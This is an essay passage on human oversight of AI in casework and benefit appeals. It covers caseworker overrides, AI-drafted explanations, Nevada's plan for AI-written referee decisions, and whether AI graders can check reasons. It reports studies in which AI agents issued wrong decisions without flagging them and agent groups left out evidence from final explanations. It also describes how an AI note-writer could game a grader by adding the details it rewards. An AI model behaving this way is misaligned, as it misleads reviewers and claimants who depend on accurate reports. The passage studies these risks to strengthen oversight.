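A reviewer can't check anything in this note. She could instead write:

> Our data show that the mother dropped out of drug treatment in March. Her clinic told me at 10:40 today that she moved to its other branch and has come every week since. The girl was hungry on two days when the family's benefits were late. A food bank will deliver from Friday. The mother could relapse, so I will call the clinic again on 1 June. If she has missed a week, I will investigate.

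This gives most of what the FRC asks of a company that departs from its code, and the reviewer can check nearly all of it:

| Fact in the note | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The treatment record was wrong | Attendance records from both branches |
| The caseworker called the clinic | The phone log, or a call to the clinic |
| Benefits were late on both days | Payment dates and the nursery's report |
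| The food bank would deliver | Its delivery list after Friday |
| She would call again on 1 June | The phone log in June |

The reviewer can also correct the treatment record and recalculate the score. If the score drops to 9, the wrong record explains most of the disagreement, and the agency should look for other families whose treatment records are wrong. If it drops only to 17, the caseworker found an error that hardly affected the score, and she should explain why the rest of the family's history doesn't worry her.

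The reviewer may still disagree with the caseworker who overrode the AI, since someone can attend a clinic every week and keep taking drugs. Even if every fact in the caseworker's explanation is true, she may have closed the case because she had nine others waiting.

### When an AI writes the explanation

A language model with access to the case file could write a note like this in seconds. Until recently, a specific explanation was some evidence that the writer had thought about the case, because they had to find the facts and connect them. Now a caseworker can decide first and then ask an AI for reasons. The AI could write an equally fluent note in favour of investigating the family.

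A reviewer should therefore give less weight to how a note reads and more to evidence that the caseworker did something. The phone log is still useful because it shows whether she called the clinic, which an AI could write in a note even if she hadn't. Details that were already in the file show very little, since the AI could have copied them.

Using AI to write an explanation isn't necessarily bad. A caseworker who has already made her decision might dictate three rough sentences and let an AI tidy them. This would make overrides easier to explain, so she might follow fewer recommendations she believes are wrong. But the agency should keep her rough sentences, which are better evidence of what she thought than the polished version.

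### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada planned to have an AI write both the decision and the reasons in appeals over unemployment benefits, which a referee decides. Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, described the plan in November 2025. A Google system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend a ruling and supply its own analysis. The referee would sign and issue the decision if they agreed with it, or revise it if they disagreed, in which case the state agency would investigate the discrepancy. The agency hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

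This makes disagreeing harder than comply or explain does, because the referee has to rewrite the decision and then face an investigation. The investigation could be useful if the agency treats it as a search for faults in the AI. If referees think they are the ones being investigated, they will sign more drafts.

Five minutes is also too little time to read the transcript of a one-hour hearing, which runs to roughly 9,000 words and would take 36 minutes at 250 words a minute. A referee who had conducted the hearing might remember enough to spot a mistake in the draft, but one who had not would have to trust it. Mistakes could be hard to fix later because, according to experts, a court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

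### Reasons without a reasoner

Pasquale argues that in many cases a person should have to think through the reasons, not merely sign them. He accepts that simple matters, such as a camera fine for running a red light, need little explanation. For other decisions he relies partly on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had read only a summary of the submissions he received. The judges held that the minister had to consider the submissions himself. Staff could help him find the facts and arguments, but he could not rely on their assessment.

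By this standard, a referee who reads only the AI's draft has not considered the appeal. American law puts more emphasis on the explanation an agency gives, so a good AI draft might satisfy a court there even if the referee had hardly read it.

Samaha argues, on the other side, that rubber-stamping can sometimes be justified as a way to get good decisions without taking too much time or money. Someone without an income may prefer a correct decision this week to a carefully considered one in three months. Nevada would have a strong argument for using the AI's rulings if it could show that they were more accurate than its referees'.

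But it would be an argument for letting the AI decide openly, with a real right of appeal to a person, not for having a referee sign reasons that they had not checked. The claimant, and later a court, would take the signature to mean that a person had weighed the evidence. Pasquale also argues that an AI lacks the felt experience needed to appreciate a claimant's situation. That may be so, but the signature would be misleading even if the AI had such experience.

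### Can an AI check the reasons?

An agency with thousands of AI-written explanations may want another AI to grade them. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, tested something similar on 11 appeals by patients whose health insurers had refused to approve treatment. Two standard AI agent setups each made five or six wrong decisions without flagging them for human review. Seck's system divides the work into steps, including one that challenges the reasoning and one that decides whether a person must review the case. By Seck's count, it got ten of the 11 right and issued no wrong decision without referring it to a person.

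Eleven cases are far too few to show how well the system works, and Seck both designed and tested it. But the result is a useful warning that an AI can produce a complete decision, with reasons, and give no sign that the decision is wrong.

Seck also summarises a larger study by Gu and colleagues, in which groups of AI agents discussed 3,600 medical cases. The groups suppressed a correct minority opinion in 24–38% of cases, depending on the data. Sometimes every agent confidently agreed on a wrong answer, and sometimes the final explanation left out evidence raised early in the discussion. An AI grader built on the same model as the writer might miss the same errors, and would have only the final explanation to assess.

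Neither study tested whether an AI can tell a caseworker's real reasons from invented ones. A grader that scores the wording would probably be easy to satisfy. If it gives points for a date, a named source and a risk, the AI that writes the notes will include all three. A safer grader would compare each claim with phone logs, payment records and visit reports, and pass any mismatch to a person.

The reviewer can also ask the caseworker the next day what the clinic told her. If she made the call, she can usually answer in a minute, but if she only approved an AI's note, she may not know that it mentioned a clinic.

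Nevada could test its referees more directly by mixing drafts with deliberate mistakes into their work and making sure that any they signed never reached a claimant. If referees signed 30 of 40 faulty drafts, the agency would know that they were not really checking them, even if the decisions read well.
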